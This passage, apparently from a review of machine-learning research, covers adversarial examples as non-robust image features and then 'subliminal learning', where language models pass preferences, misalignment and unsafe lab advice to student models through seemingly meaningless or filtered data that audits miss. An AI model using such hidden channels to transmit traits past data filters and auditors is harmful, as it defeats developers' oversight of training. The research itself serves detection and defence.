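
$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

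Here $\delta$ is a change to the image, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all those below a certain size, and $\inf$ gives the lowest value that any permitted change can produce. The attacker may therefore choose the worst change for each image separately, and the feature must still agree with the label on average. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. The average of the 10,000 weak measurements is such a feature, because its usefulness is 0.95 and the shift of 0.06 lowers that to −0.95.

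These formulas don't mention human eyesight. It enters only through the choice of $\Delta$, if the permitted changes are those that people overlook.

### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment.

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target class. In one version they drew it at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as taking the next class on the list, so that every cat became a deer.
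3. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network put it in the target class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network, from fresh starting weights, on the altered and relabeled photographs alone. Then they tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10 and with a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The restricted version has nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

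| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, shifted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

To a person, the new training sets look mislabeled. In the random version, the label has no relation to what the picture shows, but it is related to the alteration, because the attack altered each picture to suit its label. If the attack had merely found a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned to detect that quirk and done no better than guessing on ordinary photographs, which don't contain it. It did much better, so the alterations must have contained something that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

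The shifted version is a harder test because the labels never match what the training pictures visibly show. A network that learned from visible shapes would call every cat a deer and get almost nothing right on the ordinary test photographs. The new network got 43.7% right.

The experiment also worked when the new network had a different design from the first, so the alterations were not specific to the first network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the shifted set. The designs that learned the most from it were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the first network, as one would expect if attacks transfer because networks use the same features. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

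### Leaks from visible features and from the first network

The version with random labels is flawed because a faint trace of ordinary, visible features could get into the alterations, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by at most 0.1. That is far too little to turn a cat's value into a dog's. But random labels start with no relation to the feature, so if the attack always pushes the feature toward the assigned label, the average agreement between the two rises from 0 to 0.1, and a network can learn from that.

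Goh measured the leak using ten features of a linear classifier that provably withstand small changes. A new linear classifier, trained on those features of the randomly relabeled pictures, classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The comparable CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%; the 88% that Goh cites appears to be for restricted ImageNet. The leak could be larger, since Goh looked only at linear features. On the shifted set, the same procedure gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Because visible features did not help there, the 43.7% result on that set is better evidence than the higher 63.3%.

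Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the alterations might not matter. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test photographs right, and had it label the training set. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 photographs that the first had mislabeled, keeping the wrong labels and leaving the pictures unaltered. The new network got 49.7% of the ordinary test photographs right. Wallace also had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might count as an 8. A new network trained only on the clothing, with those labels, recognized 91% of handwritten digits. In Wallace's view, these are all cases of distillation, in which a network passes on what it has learned through the labels it assigns.

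Engstrom and colleagues agree with the description but reject the objection. A half-trained network may call a horse a frog because the background is green, and a second network can learn from this mistake that green suggests frogs. This works only because green backgrounds really are more common in pictures of frogs, so the second network is still learning a useful feature. The two experiments also used different kinds of labels. Wallace's were a network's own guesses, which depend on what each picture looks like. Ilyas and colleagues chose theirs at random or by a fixed rule, so only the alteration could carry anything the first network had learned. Wallace's result shows that networks can learn a lot from wrong labels, but it doesn't account for the 43.7% accuracy.

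### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do exploit one network's quirks. He trained a target network and ten others that differed from it only in their starting weights. He then searched for alterations that made the target misclassify an image while the other ten still classified it correctly. He repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of attack, letting each color value change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

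| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on it: photographs given their true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on it: photographs given the next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's alterations fooled the network they targeted almost every time, but a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing about ordinary photographs. It learned to associate what the pictures visibly showed with the shifted labels. Such alterations are simply bugs, because they depend on chance details of one network's training.

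Nakkiran also built a task that has no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule classifies the pictures correctly even after huge changes to them. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorized the wrong labels as well, it changed its answer on almost every picture after a 1% change in brightness. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that those examples would remain if the bugs were removed.

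Under the standard attack, which limits the change in each color value, the new network classified images by their visible content (40.4%) more often than by the invisible alteration (23.7%). When Nakkiran limited the total length of the change instead, the order reversed, with 27.3% for visible content and 33.2% for the alteration. How strongly a network relies on invisible patterns therefore depends on the attack method, and the 43.7% figure could change with a different attack.

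Nakkiran's most basic objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has such features. For any robust feature, one can invent a second that has the same value on every real photograph but changes wildly when a photograph is altered slightly. The definition counts this second feature as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow features that mix a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. But an attack on such a mixture would alter only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabeled pictures would learn nothing of value. Networks in their experiment did learn something useful from the relabeled pictures, so the claim rests on the experiment rather than the definition.

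Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of attack is by comparing how four freshly trained copies of a network responded to a picture before and after an attack. If the copies barely reacted, the attack had probably exploited a bug in the original network. If they reacted as they would to a picture of another class, it had probably altered a feature that all of them use. Among successful attacks with a limit of 1 step out of 255, the copies barely reacted to 64%. The share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. Attacks can therefore exploit bugs with tiny changes, while standard attacks that are allowed larger changes mostly alter shared features. Attacks that exploit bugs are also more fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recolored the pictures a little, 86% of the attacks built to exploit bugs stopped working and the network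 returned to the right answer, compared with only about 5% of standard attacks.

### Noses, whiskers and fine detail

None of these experiments identifies the patterns. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suspected that many are small pieces of things people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A piece like that could predict the animal very well but be small enough for an attack to overwrite. The patterns might instead be accidents of the dataset with no connection to what the picture shows.

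To test this, Springer and colleagues needed pictures in which only robust features predict the class. They made them with a method from Ilyas and colleagues, which uses a robust network, meaning one trained on correctly labeled adversarial examples to withstand them. For each original picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. They used the resulting pictures to test networks that they had trained on altered photographs with shifted labels. If those networks had learned only patterns unrelated to visible content, they should have done no better than guessing. They got 22% to 24% right on a small version of restricted ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

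The ImageNet result is good evidence that some invisible patterns are tied to visible ones, but the CIFAR-10 result adds little. The test also assumes that the rebuilt pictures contain no separate non-robust patterns, which is doubtful. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures. Attacks with a limit of 8 steps cut its accuracy to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the robust network used to make those pictures. Most of the successful attacks altered shared features. Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features are made up of non-robust ones, which ordinary training picks out again. This agrees with Springer's idea, but it also means nobody has cleanly separated the two kinds of feature.

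Tests that remove fine detail also suggest that networks use such patterns. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard network with a robust one on the 50,000 unaltered validation images of the full ImageNet. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the robust one was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues think that invisible patterns misled the standard network on the second group. When they filtered out the finest detail, it got 31.8% of that group right. Stronger filtering cut its accuracy on the first group to 23.7%.

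Some recovery in the second group would happen anyway. The group contains only images that the standard network got wrong, so its score starts at zero and any disturbance can only raise it. Trimming 2% off the edges moved about a third of the images out of this group, but others moved in, so its size hardly changed. Images on which the network was undecided would behave in much the same way.

In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of an image that had misled the network with the coarse structure of another image. The network gave the combination the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In these images, at least, the misleading pattern depends on how the fine detail lines up with the rest of the picture, which makes it harder to name.

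### Other training methods and other conditions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help any good learning method. Ilyas and colleagues had used only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labels. Li and colleagues also tried three methods that learn from pictures without labels: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between network designs but poorly between training methods.

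Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. Their evidence supports this as a claim about what networks learn, but it doesn't show that the patterns are absent from ordinary photographs, since the network trained on shifted labels classified those photographs well. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. Whether such a feature counts as "real" depends on whether "real" means predictive of the label or found by every good learner.

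Non-robust features may also be shortcuts in the usual sense, meaning that they fail when conditions change. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tested this on five collections of small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). They first repeated the random-label experiment. The new networks got 59% right on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The leak that Goh found may have contributed to these figures, because Mouton and colleagues did not use shifted labels. They then compared standard networks with robust ones, both on clean images and on images degraded with blur, noise, compression and similar effects.

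| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The standard networks did better on clean images and far worse on degraded ones. The same was true in the other collections, except that the robust network did not do better on degraded pneumonia X-rays. But one would expect blur and noise to destroy faint patterns, and Mouton and colleagues did not test the changes that matter most to a hospital, such as a new scanner or different patients.

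### Superposition as the cause

Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, which makes features inside the network overlap. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a false reading of a target feature. The alteration looks like noise because the changed features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on the small network that represents 100 features with 20 units. They trained 30 versions, each with rarer features than the last, which increases superposition. The networks generally became easier to attack as superposition grew, except for one dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training networks on attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features, and those features overlapped about half as much on average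 as the features in a standard network.

Researchers cannot directly adjust superposition in ResNet18, a real image network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite internal activity as a combination of a few features, and found that they reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of less robust ones. Features may therefore overlap less in robust networks. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they do not know how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

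They also explain the relabeling experiment by proposing that the alterations contain overlapping combinations of features that are really useful. If so, the new network might be learning about visible things, such as antlers, from a faint and scrambled trace of them, and ordinary photographs would not need to contain any invisible pattern. This would be a form of leakage that Goh's linear features could not detect. It would work only if both networks arranged their features in similar ways, since otherwise the second could not use a trace scrambled by the first.

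Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small artificial networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They found that features that often occur together push a network toward a particular arrangement of those features. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the features were strongly linked, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% transferred. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, the features did not overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

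Real image classifiers fit the theory less well. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier and used the overlaps between classes to predict which other classes an attack would strengthen or weaken. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual changes when the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had 10. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples, and see it as adding to the account by Ilyas and colleagues.

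By 2026 the dispute has shifted from whether adversarial examples are bugs or features to how much each cause contributes. Crawford and colleagues have the most direct estimate, but their method counts any attack that affects freshly trained copies of a network as an attack on a feature of the data. If copies trained on the same photographs also store features with the same overlaps, some of those attacks exploit how the networks store features, and the method miscounts them. Nobody has yet run the shifted-label experiment while controlling superposition, which would address this problem directly.

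### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation of it will not make sense to anyone, because it must include those patterns. Methods that force explanations to look tidy therefore hide part of what the network uses. The only way to get explanations that are both faithful and understandable, they argue, is to train the network differently, so that it relies on features people can recognize.

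Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels most influenced a robust network and a standard network when each identified a kidney in a CT scan. The pixels that mattered to the robust network lay mainly on relevant anatomy. Those that mattered to the standard network looked almost like noise, and they changed markedly after an imperceptible alteration to the image. Smoothing the standard network's map would make it look more like the robust network's map, but it would not make the networks themselves any more alike.

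The argument is sound for explanations that point to parts of a picture and rely on the viewer to see why they matter. It is weaker for explanations in general, because people can understand things they can't see. For example, the rule that averages 10,000 weak measurements is easy to state, though no one could follow it by eye. If Springer and colleagues are right, some of the patterns have names, such as the texture of a nose. If superposition is responsible, a faithful explanation would list ordinary features and the overlaps between them. The list might be very long, but it would still be meaningful. No one has yet produced such an explanation for a full-sized image classifier, so these remain possibilities.

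Training a network to resist attacks can also lower its accuracy on ordinary images. The robust network of Crawford and colleagues classified 87.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 94.1% for the standard one. Its accuracy fell to 14.2% under stronger attacks that could change each color value by 16 steps. A robust network relies less on patterns that people can't see, but explaining its predictions still requires finding out which visible patterns it uses.

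## Traits passed between language models through meaningless data

A language model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers, even though people can read every digit. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that favored owls write lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on those lists, it began to favor owls too. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

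The experiment uses distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. AI developers use distillation to make cheaper models, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to keep out unwanted material. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it, so a filter may find nothing to remove.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a GPT-4.1 model a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation) saying it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that broke a strict format. To make a student, they fine-tuned the original model (trained it further) on the small dataset of remaining answers. The student never received the owl prompt. They then asked the student, in many different wordings, to name its favorite animal.

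The student named its teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for a control student whose teacher wrote the same kind of number lists but had no favorite, so training on numbers alone does not produce the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems.

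Harmful behavior spread the same way. One teacher was broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and its student gave harmful answers even though the filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a similar test, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and 29.55% of the student's answers were misaligned.

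Cloud and colleagues searched the data for signs of the trait in three ways, none of which reliably revealed it. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify other examples, and placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without any change to its weights.

The signal also depends on which model is trained on it. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version. This suggests that the lists don't rely on ordinary associations, such as the number 9 and the nine lives of a cat, because any capable model could learn from those. The lists therefore differ from the non-robust features in photographs, which networks of different designs could all use.

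An invented example shows how readable data can hide a signal. Suppose the owl prompt raises the share of numbers ending in 7 from 10% to 10.5%. Someone who reads 100 lists of ten numbers will find about 105 such numbers instead of 100, but chance alone often causes a difference of ten. In 10,000 lists the excess is about 500, more than five times the standard deviation. Anyone who knew to count final 7s and had normal lists for comparison would notice the excess, but the count would not show that it was related to owls.

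### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, the teacher's weights after a small training step $\theta_T$, and the student's weights after one small step of imitating the teacher $\theta_S$. Then

$$(\theta_S-\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_0)\ \ge\ 0.$$

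The product is positive if the two changes point partly the same way and zero if they are at right angles. The student's step moves it toward the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever inputs the student trains on.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a formula for the first training step of a student that starts from the same weights $\theta_0$ as its teacher. Let $\Delta=\theta_T-\theta_0$ be the change in the teacher's weights. For an input $x$, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about $J(x)\Delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each weight. If the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to the average of $J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta$. The dot product of that average with $\Delta$ is the average of $\lVert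 J(x)\Delta\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative, so to this approximation the step never moves the student's weights in a direction opposed to the teacher's change.

Suppose a model has two outputs, an owl score with slope $g$ and a number score with slope $h$. A training step along $g$ raises the teacher's owl score and changes its number score in proportion to $g\cdot h$. A student with the same starting weights copies only the change in the number score, by moving along $h$. This changes the student's owl score in proportion to $(g\cdot h)^2$, so its owl score rises even if the teacher's number score fell. A student with unrelated starting weights has different slopes, $g'$ and $h'$, so its owl score changes in proportion to $(g\cdot h)(g'\cdot h')$, which is as likely to be negative as positive.

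The theorem assumes identical starting weights and a single, very small step by each model. Real students take hundreds or thousands of steps, and the slopes change along the way. They also usually learn from sampled text, which contains less information than the teacher's full outputs. The main owl experiment departs further from the assumptions because it uses a system prompt, which doesn't change any weights. The teacher's $\Delta$ is therefore zero, and the theorem doesn't predict that the student will move toward the teacher's trait. As Madl points out, the theorem also doesn't determine how much of a trait will transfer.

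### Learning digits from noise

The theorem better fits a small network that Cloud and colleagues trained to classify handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs also change during this training, but only because they share the earlier layers with the digit outputs.

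The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training data contained no digits, and nothing trained its digit outputs. Even so, it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then tested whether the theorem's mechanism lasts beyond the first step. At each step, they compared the direction that improved imitation with the one that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from those steps, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student still matched the extra outputs about equally well. This test removes the helpful part of some steps but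 keeps the harmful part of others, which could lower accuracy by itself. Still, it is good evidence that a tiny but persistent overlap transfers the skill.

Madl found that students with different starting weights did no better than guessing. When a teacher had learned scrambled labels, so that it gave every digit the wrong name, its student learned the same wrong names. This makes it unlikely that the student was just learning generally useful image features.

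Even when a student and teacher share starting weights, a trait transfers only if the outputs that the student copies reveal the change in the teacher. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to classify digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. Students with the same starting weights then copied only the digit outputs, on pictures of digits. Almost none of the confusion passed between convolutional networks, but in a small fully connected network, students made the error about 41% as often as their teachers.

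### Entangled words and added-up correlations

Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for how this happens in language models. Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement in 2025. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words, pieces of words or numbers) but computes all their scores from a few thousand internal values. It therefore can't adjust every score independently, and raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087". A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favor owls. Superposition causes the same kind of overlap inside a network.

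*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes the main evidence against this account, which is that Schrodi and colleagues showed the effect does not require entanglement. Schrodi's group traced most of the signal to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different favorites would write different numbers. That locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few different digits lead a student model to prefer owls.

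Entanglement matters in some settings. Madl trained a teacher to favor the word "seven" and had a student copy the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one. The student's probability of producing "seven" rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The effect vanished when Madl removed the overlap between "seven" and its closest neighbors in the student's output layer, but not when Madl removed an equally large random overlap. When students learned a favorite digit from lists of numbers, as in the original experiments, the digit's probability reached only 0.017. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main way the preference is passed on in that setting.

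Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account called log-linearity. They start from the approximation

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p]\ \approx\ \langle\psi(p,r),\,\varphi(s)\rangle,$$

where $s$ is a system prompt, $p$ a question and $r$ a response. The functions $\psi$ and $\varphi$ turn text into lists of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An example supports the behavior in prompt $s$ if adding that prompt makes the response more likely. Most unrelated examples have a slight positive or negative correlation with the behavior. If a dataset contains many slightly positive ones, their effects add up, as the 10,000 weak measurements did.

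In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected existing data instead of generating any. Starting with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, they prompted a teacher model to answer in Spanish and kept the pairs for which this prompt most strengthened its preference for the better answer. The pairs contained no Spanish, but a student model trained on them answered in Spanish. The researchers report that such effects persisted in models with other designs.

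That result seems to conflict with the owl experiment, where the trait mostly stayed within one model family. A plausible explanation is that models trained on similar text learn to associate the same ordinary answers with Spanish speakers, but nothing in that text would lead them to associate the same numbers with owls. The formula is consistent with both results, so it does not predict which effects will transfer between models.

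### Directions inside the model

Liu and colleagues use the same approximation to follow a trait through training. For each response, they measure a preference gap, the response's log probability under the biased prompt minus its average log probability under neutral prompts. The average gap over the teacher's own responses must be positive whenever the biased prompt changes what the teacher writes. They propose that these gaps push the student along an internal "trait direction", and that the student's behavior changes once the pushes outweigh the noise.

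At the start of training, a single example's gap only weakly predicted its effect on the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues also sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. A group's average gap had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's movement after 200 steps. This fits the idea of accumulation, but averaging over groups usually raises correlations anyway by removing noise. Stronger evidence is that penalizing movement along the trait direction cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. This penalty works only against a trait the developer already suspects, because calculating the direction requires prompts that express the trait.

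In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that traits transfer through a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behavior toward a trait when added to its internal activity. They calculated the vector by averaging the difference between a teacher's activity with a trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. The trait almost stopped transferring when they removed this vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote numbers, and it still transferred when they used the vector in place of the trait prompt. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of the effect.

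The account also helps explain why some animals fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and students generally picked up the ones whose vectors steered the model well. Four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all. Students learned even random vectors from their teachers' numbers, but they acquired a recognizable trait only when the vector could produce one.

Hadley and Gultepe, by contrast, found that students learned a steering vector if the teacher had one, but students of prompted teachers showed no sign of learning one, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. Part of this conflict may come from measurement. Hadley and Gultepe compared students with vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on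 numbers from prompted teachers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account. A difference in models does not fully explain the conflict, because both groups used Llama 3.1 8B. However, when Blank and colleagues removed and added the vector in that model, the teacher's data were paraphrased text instead of numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between owls and numbers is meaningful. They added random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. If the model had learned a meaningful link, the noise should weaken it. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They conclude that chance connections in the weights play a key role. If so, there may be no meaningful reason why certain numbers go with owls, just as there is none for a label assigned at random.

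The connections are not entirely random, though. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how each of 30 teacher traits changed a student's preference for all 30. Related traits rose together. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". This pattern appeared in all 30 settings they tested. Measures based on entangled tokens matched it poorly. The effect of adding the teacher's prompt vector to the student's activity matched it much better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

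### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning freezes a model's weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

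The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student model to favor wolves under Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt and 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Applying the LoRA weights learned in fine-tuning only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt produced most of the effect for the animals they tested this way.

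*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a later LessWrong post, challenges the claim about rank. Its experiments used the same Qwen model as Nief and colleagues but adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each rank. Traits then transferred well at low ranks with 10,000 examples. They also transferred at high ranks and with full fine-tuning, but this took far more data, up to a million examples. Training on the same 10,000 examples 40 times was less effective than training on 25,800 different ones twice, so what was lacking was distinct examples rather than training steps.

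The digit result counts against the broad claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because all of those students' weights were trained. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a digit student copies exact outputs for as many noise images as the experimenter likes, while an owl student has only numbers sampled from a prompted teacher. For language models, the success of full fine-tuning with more data is better evidence. All the weights of Madl's students were also trained, and they still acquired a hidden preference, although most of them copied full probabilities.

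LoRA therefore seems to affect how much data the transfer needs rather than whether it can happen. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering the teacher's vector from very noisy measurements, which is consistent with the need for many distinct examples. It remains unclear why low ranks need so much less data. When the LessWrong experiments used selected preference pairs instead of numbers, higher ranks acquired more of the trait, the opposite of what happened with number lists. The sensitivity to context that Nief and colleagues found is a separate result that better learning rates do not account for.

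### When reading the training data is not enough

An auditor can read a training set to check whether it mentions owls, but can't tell from reading it whether it will make a particular model favor them. The signal may consist of small differences in frequency across thousands of examples, and its effect depends on the weights of the model being trained. The same data can be harmless to one model but not to another, so an audit has to consider the model as well as the data.

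Removing the forbidden word from the training signal doesn't stop the student from learning to produce it. When Madl excluded the names of commercial entities, the student's average probability of producing the excluded name still rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value. In the experiment with "seven", also excluding the 100 tokens closest to it cut the leak from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding 100 random tokens had no effect. A filter can therefore work if its designer knows the trait and how it spreads. However, these students copied probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the leak was much larger than ordinary text would cause.

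Filtering by meaning can also fail. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report training a teacher to give dangerous advice about chemistry laboratories, then keeping only the answers that another model judged safe. A student trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions. The rate was 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student whose teacher was normal. Unlike lists of numbers, these answers were about laboratory safety, so the filter may have missed subtle bad advice, but a developer relying on it would still end up with a less safe model.

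Madl argues that which check works depends on where in the model the trait is transmitted. In the digit network, one can compute a measure called coverage before training the student. Coverage is the cosine between the student's first training step and the teacher's change in weights. Across 54 kinds of noise, it had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's later accuracy. Madl had expected noise made of fine detail to transfer little, but coverage predicted 81.5% accuracy, and the student reached 82.5%.

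Coverage was not a reliable check for preferences for single words, which travel through overlaps in the output layer. An examiner can find these preferences after training by scanning for words whose probability has risen abnormally. Neither check worked well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false statements. When Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from the training signal, the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Four audits missed this effect in two model families, so a clean result from the wrong check could give false reassurance.

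Some methods use a model to detect traits that people can't find by reading the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for prompts that reflect the trait hidden in a dataset, which recovered such prompts from selected preference pairs. Hadley and Gultepe found that the average training step a dataset would cause was correlated with the teacher's steering vector, at least when the teacher had been steered. Both methods are more promising than reading examples because they account for how a model responds to the data.

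Auditors can instead test the finished student, but the result depends on which trait they test for and how. A student that favors wolves under one system prompt may seem normal under another. In 75% of Zhao and Zhong's tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so a test for "emerald" alone could miss a larger shift toward "green". Sampling answers can also miss a trait that is still developing. In one run reported on LessWrong, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps while the sampled answers barely changed.

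In their *Nature* article, Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data come from. For a dataset of numbers, that means recording which model wrote it, under what prompt, and whether the student shares that model's ancestry. Auditors can use this record to identify the pairs of models that most need testing, which they could not do from the numbers alone, but it cannot prove that a trait has passed on.

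## Explaining one decision by scoring its inputs

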